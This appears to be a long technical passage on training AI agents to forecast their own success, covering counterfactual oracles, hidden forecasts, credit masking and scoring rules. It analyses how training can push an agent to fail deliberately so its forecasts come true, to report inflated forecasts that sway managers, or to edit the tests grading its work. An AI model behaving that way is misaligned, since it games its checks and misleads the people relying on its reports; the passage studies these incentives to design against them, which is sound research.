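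A stricter approach excludes live use from training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed dataset, so that the effects of its deployed predictions never serve as a reward signal. A developer could apply this to self-forecasts by training the forecaster on a saved set of past attempts whose forecasts nobody read. However, the labels describe the agent that made those attempts, so they go out of date whenever the agent improves.

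### Why imagined erasures are not enough

When real answers are erased, users have to do without them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids this with an oracle whose answers are erased only in its planner's model of the world. The oracle can act only by displaying text on a screen. In the model, people always see a blank screen, and the planner works out which text would best predict what happens in that modeled world. The oracle then displays that text to real people.

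To do this, the planner must know how people behave when the screen is blank. Holtman notes that the record of past events would contain no blank screens unless someone arranged them, and describes the real erasures in the 2017 design as a kind of exploration, in which a system tries an action to learn its effects. A more sophisticated learner might instead use past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them as little as a blank screen.

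In the manager example, data from episodes in which the manager saw the forecast cannot determine the chance of success when the manager sees none. Suppose a developer has a million such episodes, enough to establish beyond doubt that the chance of success is 0.3 + 0.5f. No value of f stands for "no forecast", so the developer cannot use the formula to calculate the chance of success without one. That chance is 0.5 in the example, but it could be 0.4 with a different manager who responds to every forecast in the same way. The developer can distinguish the two managers only with data from episodes in which the manager sees no forecast.

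Language models add another difficulty, because a developer cannot open one up and replace the manager's screen with a blank one. The nearest equivalent is to instruct the model to answer as if nobody will read the forecast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains why the effect of such an instruction is hard to predict. Historical text contains no cases in which the model's own predictions influenced the data, and none in which they should have but did not, so training on it favors neither allowing for that influence nor ignoring it. Further training on shown episodes would make matters worse, because their results already include the manager's response.

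*Conditioning Predictive Models* also considers asking the model to assume that people had agreed to let a random number generator decide whether to ignore its output, and that the generator told them to ignore it. The paper is mostly pessimistic about this approach, partly because the model might conclude that a deceptive AI had tampered with the generator. If the trainer actually withholds forecasts in, say, one episode in twenty, the model learns from results that occurred and does not have to imagine an unusual world.

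### From the oracle to the agent

The parts of the oracle design carry over to self-forecasts as follows.

| Oracle | Self-forecast | What the developer must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Question: the value of F | Whether the attempt passes its check, coded 1 or 0 | The attempt goes ahead, and the check runs, even when nobody sees the forecast |
| Readers: the oracle's users | Managers, routing software and the acting process | None of them receives the forecast in a withheld episode |
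| Erasure, E | A random draw with probability ε | The agent cannot predict the draw |
| Grader | The task's check and the scoring formula | The check does not depend on the forecast |

The best answer, E(F | E), becomes the agent's chance of success when nobody responds to its forecast. That chance depends on what people do when no forecast arrives. The 50% chance in the example assumes that the manager gives attempts without a forecast a certain amount of time, so the correct forecast changes if the manager later changes that amount.

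The question must have an answer in the withheld episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if someone tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. Likewise, a developer who cancels expensive attempts before they finish has no outcomes to grade the forecasts against. One withheld episode can be used to grade several forecasts, since Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the oracle to answer many questions within one erasure, with the scores added up. An agent could forecast its success at the start, halfway through and at the end, as long as all three forecasts stay hidden.

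They also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. A self-forecast between 0 and 100 already comes from a short list, and reading it is unlikely to lead anyone to release a dangerous system. But it could lead a manager to cancel a run, so a short list does not make the forecast safe to grade after someone has read it.

A developer who adapts the formula can easily lose the zero reward in episodes where the manager sees the forecast, because an agent's trainer usually wants to reward success in every episode. Suppose the trainer pays 1 for each success, subtracts the Brier score in the 10% of episodes where the forecast is withheld, and lets the algorithm credit the whole reward to the forecast. When f rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of success in shown episodes rises by 0.25, which adds 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 to the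 expected reward. The expected penalty from withheld episodes grows by only 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the agent again does best to report 1. To keep the oracle's incentive, the trainer must give the forecast no credit for success in shown episodes.

Another problem is that the model might exploit its grader. Wei Dai first argued that it could not do so if the grader simply measured the distance between a stored answer and an independent label. In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objected that the grader is still a physical system that a capable oracle might tamper with, and Dai revised the claim. Christiano replied that the usual training method, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error, would not push it towards tampering. That reply is less reassuring for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. A coding agent, for example, may be able to edit the tests that grade its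 work, and if doing so earns a reward, training will reinforce it even when the forecast is hidden.

The most important difference is that an oracle can affect the outcome only through its answer, whereas an agent also produces the outcome. Erasure cuts the path from the forecast through its readers to the result. The direct path from the agent's actions to the result has to stay, because the agent could not do the task without it.

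Armstrong and O'Rourke could ignore the F² term, but it matters for an agent. When a result is either 1 or 0, F² equals F, so the term adds 1 to the score for success. The two versions of the score still favour the same forecast, but no longer the same actions. The version 2oF − o² weights success and the Brier score equally, as Damani and colleagues later did to train language models, and an agent scores better under it by trying than by giving up. The version −(F − o)² is the Brier score alone, which favours deliberate failure even if no one ever reads the forecast.

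## Hiding the forecast from the process that does the task

The counterfactual oracle is scored only in the few episodes where nobody reads its answer. If nobody needs the forecast during the task, the developer can score it in every episode. The model gives its forecast, a program stores it where the process doing the task cannot reach it, and the trainer scores it after the check for success has run. Managers and routing programs must not see the forecast either.

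In the manager example, the best report is 0.5, as it was for the oracle. But a thousand attempts now give a thousand graded forecasts, compared with about a hundred for an oracle with a withholding rate of 0.1.

Developers can obtain a hidden forecast in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the forecaster knows. Suppose half the tasks have an 80% chance of success and the other half have a 20% chance. A forecaster that cannot tell the two groups apart does best to report 0.5 every time, for an expected Brier loss of 0.25. One that can tell them apart reports 0.8 or 0.2, which lowers the expected loss to 0.16. One that can inspect the finished work and recognise every error could reach zero. An ideal forecaster never does worse with more information, although real models sometimes do.

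### Asking before the work begins

The simplest method is to ask for the forecast in a separate call to the model. The developer sends the model the task, records the probability of success it returns, and then starts the attempt in a fresh context that contains neither the question nor the reply, so the forecast cannot influence the attempt.

*Blind Spots* used a version of this in which the prompt contained only the task instruction and a request for the model's chance of success, as one number between 0 and 1. It averaged five replies per task and compared them with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts. On the easier benchmark, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances by the 13 points mentioned earlier. Two 9-billion-parameter models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points.

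GLM-5.2's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. It succeeded in 72.8% of its attempts, so forecasting 73% for every task would have scored about 0.20. The smaller models scored 0.30 and 0.40, while constant forecasts at their own success rates would have scored about 0.25 and 0.24. Their forecasts still had some value. Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success on a task that it solved once in 32 attempts, but 88% on another that it never solved.

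Part of the problem may be that the instruction leaves out facts that affect the result. Qwen3.5-9B's average score on the easier benchmark ranged from 25.0% to 43.1% depending on the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. The forecasting prompt did not describe the harness. A developer can easily add that description, along with any limits on time or steps.

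The forecaster can also investigate before it answers. Kaddour and colleagues gave their forecasters read-only access to the code and its version history. Read-only access kept them from seeing test results, and it keeps a forecaster from leaving a file or comment that the coding agent could find later.

Even a well-informed forecaster cannot know beforehand how a particular attempt will go. Hathidara measured this limit using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. After its first action but before any feedback, the untrained household agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. Training raised this to between 0.64 and 0.70. The first-step AUROC among attempts at the same task stayed close to 0.5, so the agent had learned which tasks it was likely to fail but could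 not tell which attempts at a given task would fail.

### Asking after the final answer

A forecaster that waits until the end of an attempt can take all of it into account. The models that Damani and colleagues trained with RLCR stated their confidence after their answer. Because a language model writes its text in order, that confidence could not affect the answer already written.

A program must save the agent's finished work and end the agent's access to it before asking for the forecast. Otherwise the agent could report a low chance of success, then go back and fix the error, which would make its forecast wrong.

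A developer can still use a forecast made after the attempt to decide which patches to accept automatically and which to send to reviewers. The developer can then grade every forecast, as long as the check runs on a copy of the patch saved before review. But the forecast comes too late for the developer to skip the attempt or have the agent try another approach.

Kaddour and colleagues compared forecasts made at different times for recorded attempts at 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that typically involve several files. The table gives each model's average forecast, followed by its AUROC.

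| When the forecaster answered | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeeded) | Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| After a quarter of the steps | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| After half | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| After three quarters | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| With the finished patch | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
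| With the finished patch, told to find bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

Gemini was even more overconfident before the work than after it.

For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked successes above failures slightly more often than ordinary forecasts made from the finished patch, but none of the differences is statistically significant on its own. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for the early forecast and 0.46 to 0.70 for the late one. These results do not establish that early forecasts are better, but they give no sign that seeing the patch helped.

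Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the forecaster from the difficulty of the task. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the agent started, the forecaster put the chance of success at 45% and cited the risk that the agent might lack the exact name of an internal option. The forecaster raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a patch that looked sensible, but the patch failed.

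Telling forecasters to look for bugs lowered their estimates by about 13 to 15 points and raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by almost the same amount for good and bad patches, so the ranking did not improve. Rescaling the model's ordinary forecasts to match the observed success rates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. With the other two models, estimates fell further for bad patches than for good ones, but again the difference could be due to chance.

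None of these forecasters was trained to forecast. A developer who grades every hidden forecast collects the data needed to rescale the forecasts or train a better forecaster.

### A second model that reads the transcript

Another option is to give the record of the attempt to a second model. That model can see which commands failed, whether the agent ran the tests, and whether it kept repeating itself. It can also make forecasts during the attempt that the agent never sees.

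The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected partway through attempts show that a model can become less confident without getting better at telling which attempts will succeed. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, which was below its true success rate. It fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed. Only Gemini 3 Pro got better at telling them apart.

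These forecasts are also harder to time on a live agent, because nobody knows when it is a quarter of the way through until it has finished. A developer could instead ask for them after a fixed number of steps, and should compare forecasts made at the same step. Failing attempts ran longer in Hathidara's simulator, so a transcript reader could look skilled just by counting steps. A score based only on the number of steps taken so far had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, higher than the untrained agent's 0.74.

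*Blind Spots* tested whether a transcript reader can pick out a successful attempt from several at the same task, where knowing the task's difficulty doesn't help. The transcripts contained the agent's visible messages, commands and outputs, but not its private reasoning. Each reader scored 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at every task in the easier benchmark, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring attempt for each task. Picking at random would have given a success 42.0% of the time, and a perfect reader would have reached 85.0%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54.2% when it judged its own attempts, and GLM-5.2 reached 64.6%.

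A stronger reader can therefore learn things from a transcript that no forecast made beforehand could include, but a weak one can be badly misled. Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful on the task it solved only once.

### Reading the model's activations

A developer can also predict success without asking any model for a forecast, by applying a linear probe to the agent's activations, the numbers a language model computes as it reads a prompt. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The developer chooses the weights by fitting the probe to past successes and failures. The probe adds nothing to the text that the agent reads. Its output is not strictly a self-forecast, because the agent never states it, but it can be graded in the same way.

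Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tried this with a 4-billion-parameter model and 444 programming problems. The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. On held-out problems, it predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the model's first attempt would pass. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that varied linearly with prompt length, the probe still reached 0.842.

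This is much higher than the scores from the SWE-bench Pro forecasts, but the comparison is not fair because the tasks were so different. Di Cicco's problems ranged from easy to hard and each needed a single piece of code, while the SWE-bench Pro agents worked for up to about 15 minutes on tasks that were nearly all difficult.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on more models and found that they worked less well when a model reasoned for longer. At the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-20B solved 86.6% of mathematics problems and a linear probe predicted its successes with an AUROC of 0.78. At the highest setting, the model solved 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76 at the highest setting, but it did worse than the linear one at predicting the model's success rate on each problem.

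The activations at the end of the prompt cannot contain information that the model finds only while doing the task. An agent that reads files and runs tests will find much more of it than a model that solves a mathematics problem in one reply, so a probe on the prompt may be even less useful for agents, though these experiments did not test that.

Much of a probe's ability to predict success may also come from the wording of the task. For one small coding model, Lugoloobi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 for the probe and 0.86 for a simple formula that used only the words in the question. For another model, the formula did slightly better than the probe. A developer should make this comparison before concluding that the activations contain information about the model's abilities that the question's wording doesn't provide.

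A probe can also go out of date as training changes the model. Hathidara found this with a different internal signal, the model's uncertainty about which token to write next. In a shopping simulator, low uncertainty predicted success with an AUROC of 0.81 before training and 0.43 afterwards, which is worse than guessing. A developer who keeps training the agent must therefore keep refitting the probe to new episodes.

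### What a separate forecaster costs

Damani and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between a separate forecaster and a model that forecasts its own success. They trained one model on success alone, then fitted three forecasters to its solutions. Two were 7-billion-parameter classifiers that read the question and the solution and returned a probability, one trained with the log score and the other with the Brier score. The third was a linear probe on the solving model's final layer. The table compares all three with RLCR.

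| Forecaster | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Unfamiliar data after HotpotQA training: calibration error | Maths: calibration error | Maths: AUROC | Unfamiliar data after maths training: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, log score | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Classifier, Brier score | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
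| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

After training on HotpotQA, RLCR was better calibrated than every separate forecaster, both on HotpotQA and on unfamiliar data. But on mathematics, the classifiers matched its calibration and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Separate forecasters need more computation, since the developer has to train and run a second large model. The probe avoids most of this extra computation but was the least accurate on HotpotQA.

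Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may generalise better because one model can use the same internal representations for solving a problem and judging the solution. If so, any separate forecaster would be at a disadvantage. But they also suggest that writing an analysis before giving a number helps, and one of their tests supports this. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on unfamiliar data. Both figures are slightly worse than the log-score classifier's, which also wrote no analysis. Much of RLCR's advantage may therefore come from the written analysis, and a developer could train a separate forecaster to write one too. The test is not conclusive, because the RLCR model had learned to forecast with an analysis.

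### What the agent can no longer do

Hiding the forecast also prevents anyone from using it to change the plan, stop the attempt or call for help, though the agent may still judge its chances in its own reasoning.

Hiding the forecast can mean giving up large savings. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose which of several models should answer each question. On one mathematics benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best single model while cutting the cost of running the models by up to 70%. In Hathidara's household simulator, even the untrained agent could have raised its success rate from 20% to 36% by attempting only the half of the tasks where it was most confident early on. A person or a stronger model could have taken the other half.

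Hiding the forecast does less harm when no good help is available. Di Cicco's model failed 266 problems on its first attempt. It then had up to four more attempts at each, with its old code and the error message, and solved only 20. A forecast of failure would have achieved little if it only prompted the model to try again, but it might have been much more useful if it sent the problem to a better programmer.

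### Confidence written during the task

Hathidara's agent wrote its confidence below each action instead of forecasting in a separate call. The number came too late to affect that action, but it could affect the next one if the agent saw it on its next turn.

Each turn began with a log of what the agent had already done. If the log includes earlier confidence scores, the agent reads its own forecasts before it acts. Hathidara describes the history as containing the prompt, earlier actions and feedback from the simulator, so it is unclear whether the scores stayed in the log. To hide the scores, a developer needs a program that deletes them from the log before building the next prompt. The agent can then forecast at every step without reading its earlier forecasts.

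Deleting the forecast lines changes only what the agent reads. An accurate forecast could still reinforce the action above it, because the two shared credit in Hathidara's training.

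## Keeping the forecast's score from rewarding the actions

The same model usually writes the forecast and chooses the actions. If the forecast's score counts towards the reward for the actions, training can make the model fail more often and predict failure more often, even when the forecast is hidden.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success on a kind of task. A program requests its forecast in a separate call, receives 0.3 and hides the reply. A failed attempt then has a Brier loss of 0.09, and a successful one has a loss of 0.49. If the algorithm rewards the actions using that score alone, it makes the actions in failed attempts more likely. As the agent fails more often, a lower forecast becomes more accurate, which widens the gap in favour of failure. This can happen even though the forecasting call and the attempt exchange no information, because the agent only needs to identify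 the kind of task in each.

This argument is based on how the training algorithm works, not on experiments with agents whose forecasts are hidden. The closest evidence is the run in which Damani and colleagues rewarded only the forecast and accuracy fell to zero. Their model wrote its confidence after its answer, so the answer cannot have been a response to that number. However, the model could see its answer when it chose the number, which makes it easier to fail and predict failure together than with two separate calls.

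Whether anyone can read the forecast and whether the actions receive credit for its score are separate choices, which gives four cases.

| Can the acting process or a manager read the forecast? | Do the actions get credit for the forecast's score? | What training can still reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Forecasts that make the result more predictable, and actions that make the result match the forecast |
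| Yes | No | Forecasts that make the result more predictable through their readers, such as a report of 1 to the manager |
| No | Yes | Failing and forecasting failure, with no communication between the two |
| No | No | No direct incentive to fail or to misreport, though forecast training can still affect the actions through shared weights |

A large enough reward for success also removes the incentive to fail when the forecast is hidden, but the equal weighting gives the agent little extra reward for succeeding after a low forecast. If the actions are rewarded for the result alone, a success always earns 1 more than a failure.

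### How credit masking works

Credit masking gives each token credit only for the reward that concerns it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used it in a method called Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). Their method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. It works as follows:

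1. The model writes eight responses to a question. Each has an answer block, containing the reasoning and the final answer, and then a confidence block, containing a number from 0 to 1.
2. The answer block earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence block earns a separate reward for being close to a target.
3. For each of the two rewards, the algorithm subtracts the average over the eight responses and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. The result is called the advantage, and is positive for a response that did better than the group's average.
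4. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A mask ensures that answer tokens use only the answer's advantage and confidence tokens only the confidence's advantage.

For token j of response i, the advantage is therefore

A(i, j) = m(i, j) · A_answer(i) + (1 − m(i, j)) · A_confidence(i),

where m(i, j) is 1 for a token in the answer block and 0 for a token in the confidence block.

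Suppose two attempts at the same task, one successful and one not, both begin with a forecast of 0.1. With w = 1 and λ = 2, the success earns −0.62 and the failure −0.02, for an average of −0.32. If we leave out the division by the standard deviation, then without a mask every token in the successful attempt gets an advantage of −0.30 and every token in the failed one gets +0.30, so training reinforces the mistakes. With a mask, the successful actions get +0.5 and the failed ones −0.5. The forecasts still get opposite credit for their scores, but this cancels out because both forecasts are the same number.

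With masking, λ needs much less careful tuning. A trainer can give the forecast's score ten times the weight of success without giving the agent an incentive to fail, because the score is no longer used to train the actions.

Ma and colleagues trained models to answer mathematics and coding questions in a single response. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the same division for agents that use tools. The task segment contains the reasoning, the tool calls and the answer, and a separate segment contains the agent's confidence and its analysis of its own reliability. Another agent then learns to use that confidence in its own decisions, so masking alone does not put this design in the last row of the table.

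A developer can apply the mask to an agent that forecasts at every step, like Hathidara's household agent, by treating each action line and each confidence line as a separate block. Free-form reasoning is harder to divide because one sentence can contain both a forecast and a plan, as in "the tests will probably fail, so I'll try another library". Asking for the forecast in a separate call avoids this problem because everything in that call belongs to the forecast.

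### What masking did in training

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of competition and textbook problems. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. When they stopped separating the two objectives, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error rose to 0.258. RLCR, which rewards the whole response with success minus the Brier score, had 56.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.139.

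In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) later trained the same model with all three methods as part of testing their own method. They ran each method three times and used seven mathematics and four coding test sets.

| Training method | Ma: accuracy | Ma: calibration error | Fan, maths: accuracy | Fan, maths: calibration error | Fan, code: accuracy | Fan, code: calibration error |
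|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, success only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |
| DCPO without separation | 57.3% | 0.258 | – | – | – | – |

DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR in the new runs, by 4.0 points in mathematics and 2.3 in code. Its gain in calibration did not replicate, since RLCR had the lower calibration error in both subjects. In mathematics, DCPO was no better calibrated than a model trained on success alone.

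The experiment without separation is also hard to interpret. Its calibration error was 0.258, about twice that of RLCR, which does not separate the two objectives either. Shared credit therefore cannot by itself explain an error that large, and some of it may come from combining shared credit with DCPO's particular confidence reward.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Confidence Before Answering*, using CoCA, a method in which the model states its confidence before it answers. Masking appeared to lower accuracy on mathematics, which was 49.9% with masks and 52.75% with shared credit. Accuracy on code and factual questions was almost the same either way. Masking improved the forecasts on code, where the AUROC was 0.74 with masks and 0.52 with shared credit.

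One possible reason for the different result is that CoCA compares every forecast with the success rate of the whole group, not with the result of that attempt. Two attempts with the same forecast therefore get the same forecasting score even if only one succeeds, so shared credit does not directly favour the failed one, and masking has less to fix. A few answers can also noticeably change the mathematics average, because it includes two years of the AIME, a high-school competition with 30 problems a year.

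Shared credit is still unsafe with a group target. If most attempts in a group are refusals with a forecast near 0, the target also falls to near 0. A real attempt with a forecast of 0.6 then gets a poor score, even if it succeeds. Something like this may have happened when Li and colleagues trained a model for accuracy and then on the confidence reward alone. Its responses became much shorter while its confidence reward rose. When given a simple problem about parallel vectors, the model forecast 0.003 and replied that it needed more context.

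### Why reports of RLCR's accuracy cost disagree

Ma and colleagues found that a model trained with RLCR scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 40.0% for a model trained only on success. But Damani and colleagues found that accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both of their main tasks, and Tan and colleagues also found little loss in accuracy with the same reward.

Part of the disagreement depends on whether the success-only model was asked to state its confidence, which it had not learned to do in training. With that request, it scored 40.0% on the AIME and 57.4% on average. Without it, the model scored 42.5% and 60.4%. RLCR's average of 56.5% is therefore 0.9 points below the success-only model's average with the request and 3.9 points below its average without it. DCPO's 60.8% is the most useful comparison for judging shared credit, since that model also learned to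 state its confidence during training.

The AIME result is also less certain than it looks. Each model answered the 30 problems four times, so the 7.2-point gap is about nine answers out of 120. RLCR also scored 4.2 points lower on the 2025 AIME, but on the other three test sets it scored 1.6 to 3.0 points higher than the success-only model that had to state its confidence. The three training runs by Fan and colleagues, where RLCR scored 2.4 points below success-only training in mathematics and 2.8 points below in code, are better evidence that it lowers performance.

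Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a "gradient conflict" between accuracy and calibration. A gradient is the direction in which training changes the model's weights. They prove that if a model is overconfident on average, and its more confident attempts are more often right, a small step towards better calibration also lowers accuracy, because it makes the confident attempts less likely.

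The proof does not establish that RLCR has this problem, because it concerns a loss that compares average confidence with average accuracy, whereas RLCR compares each forecast with its own result. After an overconfident forecast of 0.9, the Brier loss is 0.01 for a success and 0.81 for a failure, so RLCR's forecasting score favours success. It favours failure only after forecasts below 0.5. The conflict should therefore appear on hard problems once the model has learned to forecast low. This fits the performance drops on the AIME and the absence of one on MATH-500, where the model answered about 90% correctly.

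How much the forecast's score affects the reasoning may also depend on whether the training algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both left out this division, while the formulas of Ma and colleagues include it. Suppose four attempts at a hard problem all fail, three with a forecast of 0.02 and one with 0.06. Their RLCR rewards are −0.0004 three times and −0.0036 once. Without the division, the advantages are +0.0008 and −0.0024, too small to have much effect. With it, they become about +0.58 and −1.73. A group with one success and three failures, rewarded only for success, gives +1.73 and −0.58. The division therefore makes a trivial difference between forecasts affect the reasoning as strongly as a correct answer would, although all four attempts were wrong. A mask would limit that effect to the confidence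 block.

If the RLCR runs by Ma and colleagues used this division, it could account for some of the lost accuracy, but this wasn't tested in any of the experiments. The runs by Damani and colleagues also differed in other ways. They compared 32 responses per question instead of 8, which gives a steadier average. They started from an older model without instruction training and left out problems that a weaker model could solve more than 70% of the time. Their mathematics tests were still much easier than the AIME, and their model answered 73% correctly.

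For a developer, the disagreement is mostly about how much shared credit hurts performance. With equal weights, it seems to reduce it only slightly on problems the agent can usually solve and perhaps by several points on hard ones. Masking removes the main reason to expect this drop.

### The confidence reward also has to be proper

Masking determines which tokens receive the forecast's score, but it does not ensure that the score rewards honesty. Ma and colleagues prove that if the scoring rule is strictly proper, the best forecast under DCPO equals the model's chance of being right. But the reward they use in training is the negative absolute difference between the forecast and the target, and Tan and colleagues point out that this rule is not proper.

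If the target is a single result, coded 1 or 0, the expected absolute error of a forecast f is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + (1 − 2p)f.

The expected error is a straight line in the forecast f, so an agent minimizes it by reporting 1 if its chance of success p is above one half and 0 if p is below. An agent with a 60% chance of success has an expected error of 0.48 if it reports 0.6, but 0.40 if it reports 1.

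DCPO partly fixes this by mixing the attempt's own result with the group's average. With equal weights and a large group, if an agent has a 60% chance of success, the target is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8 when it succeeds and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 when it fails. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is the median of the target, which is 0.8 because the agent succeeds more than half the time. That is closer to the truth than 1 but still 20 percentage points too high. With groups of eight, as in the experiments, the best forecast is 0.75.

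For a large group, the best report is (1 + p)/2 when p is above one half and p/2 when it is below. The error is largest when p is near one half. The agent's best report is about 0.76 when p is 0.51 and about 0.25 when p is 0.49. A manager who saw those two reports would think the tasks were very different.

If the target is the group's average alone, the best report is close to p. But that target contains almost no information about the particular attempt, so training does little to teach the model to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, using only the group average raised the calibration error from 0.128 to 0.209, while using only individual results raised it to 0.138. The theory suggests the opposite order for a model that is unsure of its answers. But a model that can often tell whether a finished answer is right has chances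 of success close to 0 or 1, where extreme forecasts do less harm. The models also trained for only about 120 steps, so they may not have reached the forecasts that maximise the reward.

Squared error avoids the problem. Fan and colleagues worked out the best forecast when the target is mixed and the loss is squared. Write μ for the chance that this attempt succeeds, given everything the forecaster has seen, and p for the average chance on the task. With equal mixing and groups of eight, the best forecast is

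0.5625μ + 0.4375p.

If the forecaster answers before the work and knows nothing specific to that attempt, μ equals p and an honest forecast scores best. If it has read a finished attempt and gives it a 90% chance of success, on a task with an average success rate of 60%, it scores best by reporting 0.77. A developer can therefore use group averages to reduce noise in forecasts made before the work, but should grade each forecast made afterwards against the result of that attempt.

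Dividing by the standard deviation can distort even a proper score. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that it makes GRPO favour overconfident forecasts of uncertain events. Suppose an event happens four times out of five, and several forecasts of it lie close to 0.8. Under the Brier score, raising a forecast slightly helps if the event happens but hurts four times as much if it does not, which keeps the forecasts at 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales both effects to the same size. The algorithm then pushes forecasts up four times as often as it pushes them down, with equal strength, so they rise towards 1.

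*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast outside events, shows that the distortion can also flatten forecasts or shift probability between outcomes, depending on how much the scores vary after each outcome. In both papers' analyses, every forecast in a group is scored against the same outcome. Each of an agent's attempts has its own result, so the size of the distortion may differ. Leaving out the division in the confidence block, as *AlphaBet* does for its forecasts, makes it unnecessary to work out that size.

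### Forecasts made before the work need protection from the task reward

In DCPO, the forecast comes after the answer, so it cannot affect whether the answer is right. Rewarding the confidence tokens when the answer is right would add noise to their training but would not favour any particular number.

A forecast made before the actions can affect the result if anyone can read it. If the forecast's tokens get credit for success, training favours telling the manager that the probability of success is 1. The developer therefore needs two masks, one to stop the forecast's score from rewarding the actions and another to stop the reward for success from reaching the forecast's tokens.

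CoCA uses both. It rewards the confidence tokens only for how close the forecast is to the group's success rate, and the answer tokens only for being right. This made a forecast available after about 10 tokens on mathematics problems, compared with about 840 for RLCR. Li and colleagues suggest using such early forecasts to choose a model or stop an attempt.

Even with both masks, a forecast is not safe to grade after someone has acted on it. In the manager example, the Brier score alone already favours a report of 1. CoCA's model can also read its confidence while it answers, because the number stays in the text. The answer tokens are rewarded only for correctness, which counters any tendency to try less hard after a low number, but ruling out that influence requires removing the number before the model starts answering.

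### What shared weights leave in place

A mask controls which tokens the algorithm reinforces, but the same weights produce every token, so changing them to improve the forecasts can also change the agent's actions.

The forecast update's side effects on the actions are a weaker problem than shared credit. With a mask, the update depends on how well the model predicted attempts it has already made, and no term rewards the model for making its attempts more predictable. The side effects could therefore help or harm the actions, but nothing in the update specifically favors failure.

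Rewarding a model's reasoning about its confidence can still have a large effect on its answers. Fan and colleagues' method separates credit as DCPO does, but it reads the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains it directly with squared error. The model also writes an analysis of its confidence after the answer. When they stopped rewarding that analysis, mathematics accuracy fell from 75.3% to 69.6%, even though the reward had applied only to text written after the answer. They suggest that learning to reason about confidence improves the model's answers. The comparison used a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

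Li and colleagues found a small effect in the other direction. Across three model sizes, CoCA with both masks scored 1.7 to 2.6 points lower on mathematics accuracy than models trained only on success and not asked for a confidence. Some of this gap may come from having to write a number first rather than from training the forecast.

A trainer can also link the forecast and the actions on purpose. Fan and colleagues give more weight to attempts whose result was far from the forecast, reasoning that a model learns more from surprises. Mathematics accuracy was 75.3% with this weighting and 72.1% in a single run without it. The weights are always positive, so they never turn a penalty for failure into a reward. But training then discourages a predicted failure less than a surprising one, which restores some of the connection the mask was meant to remove.

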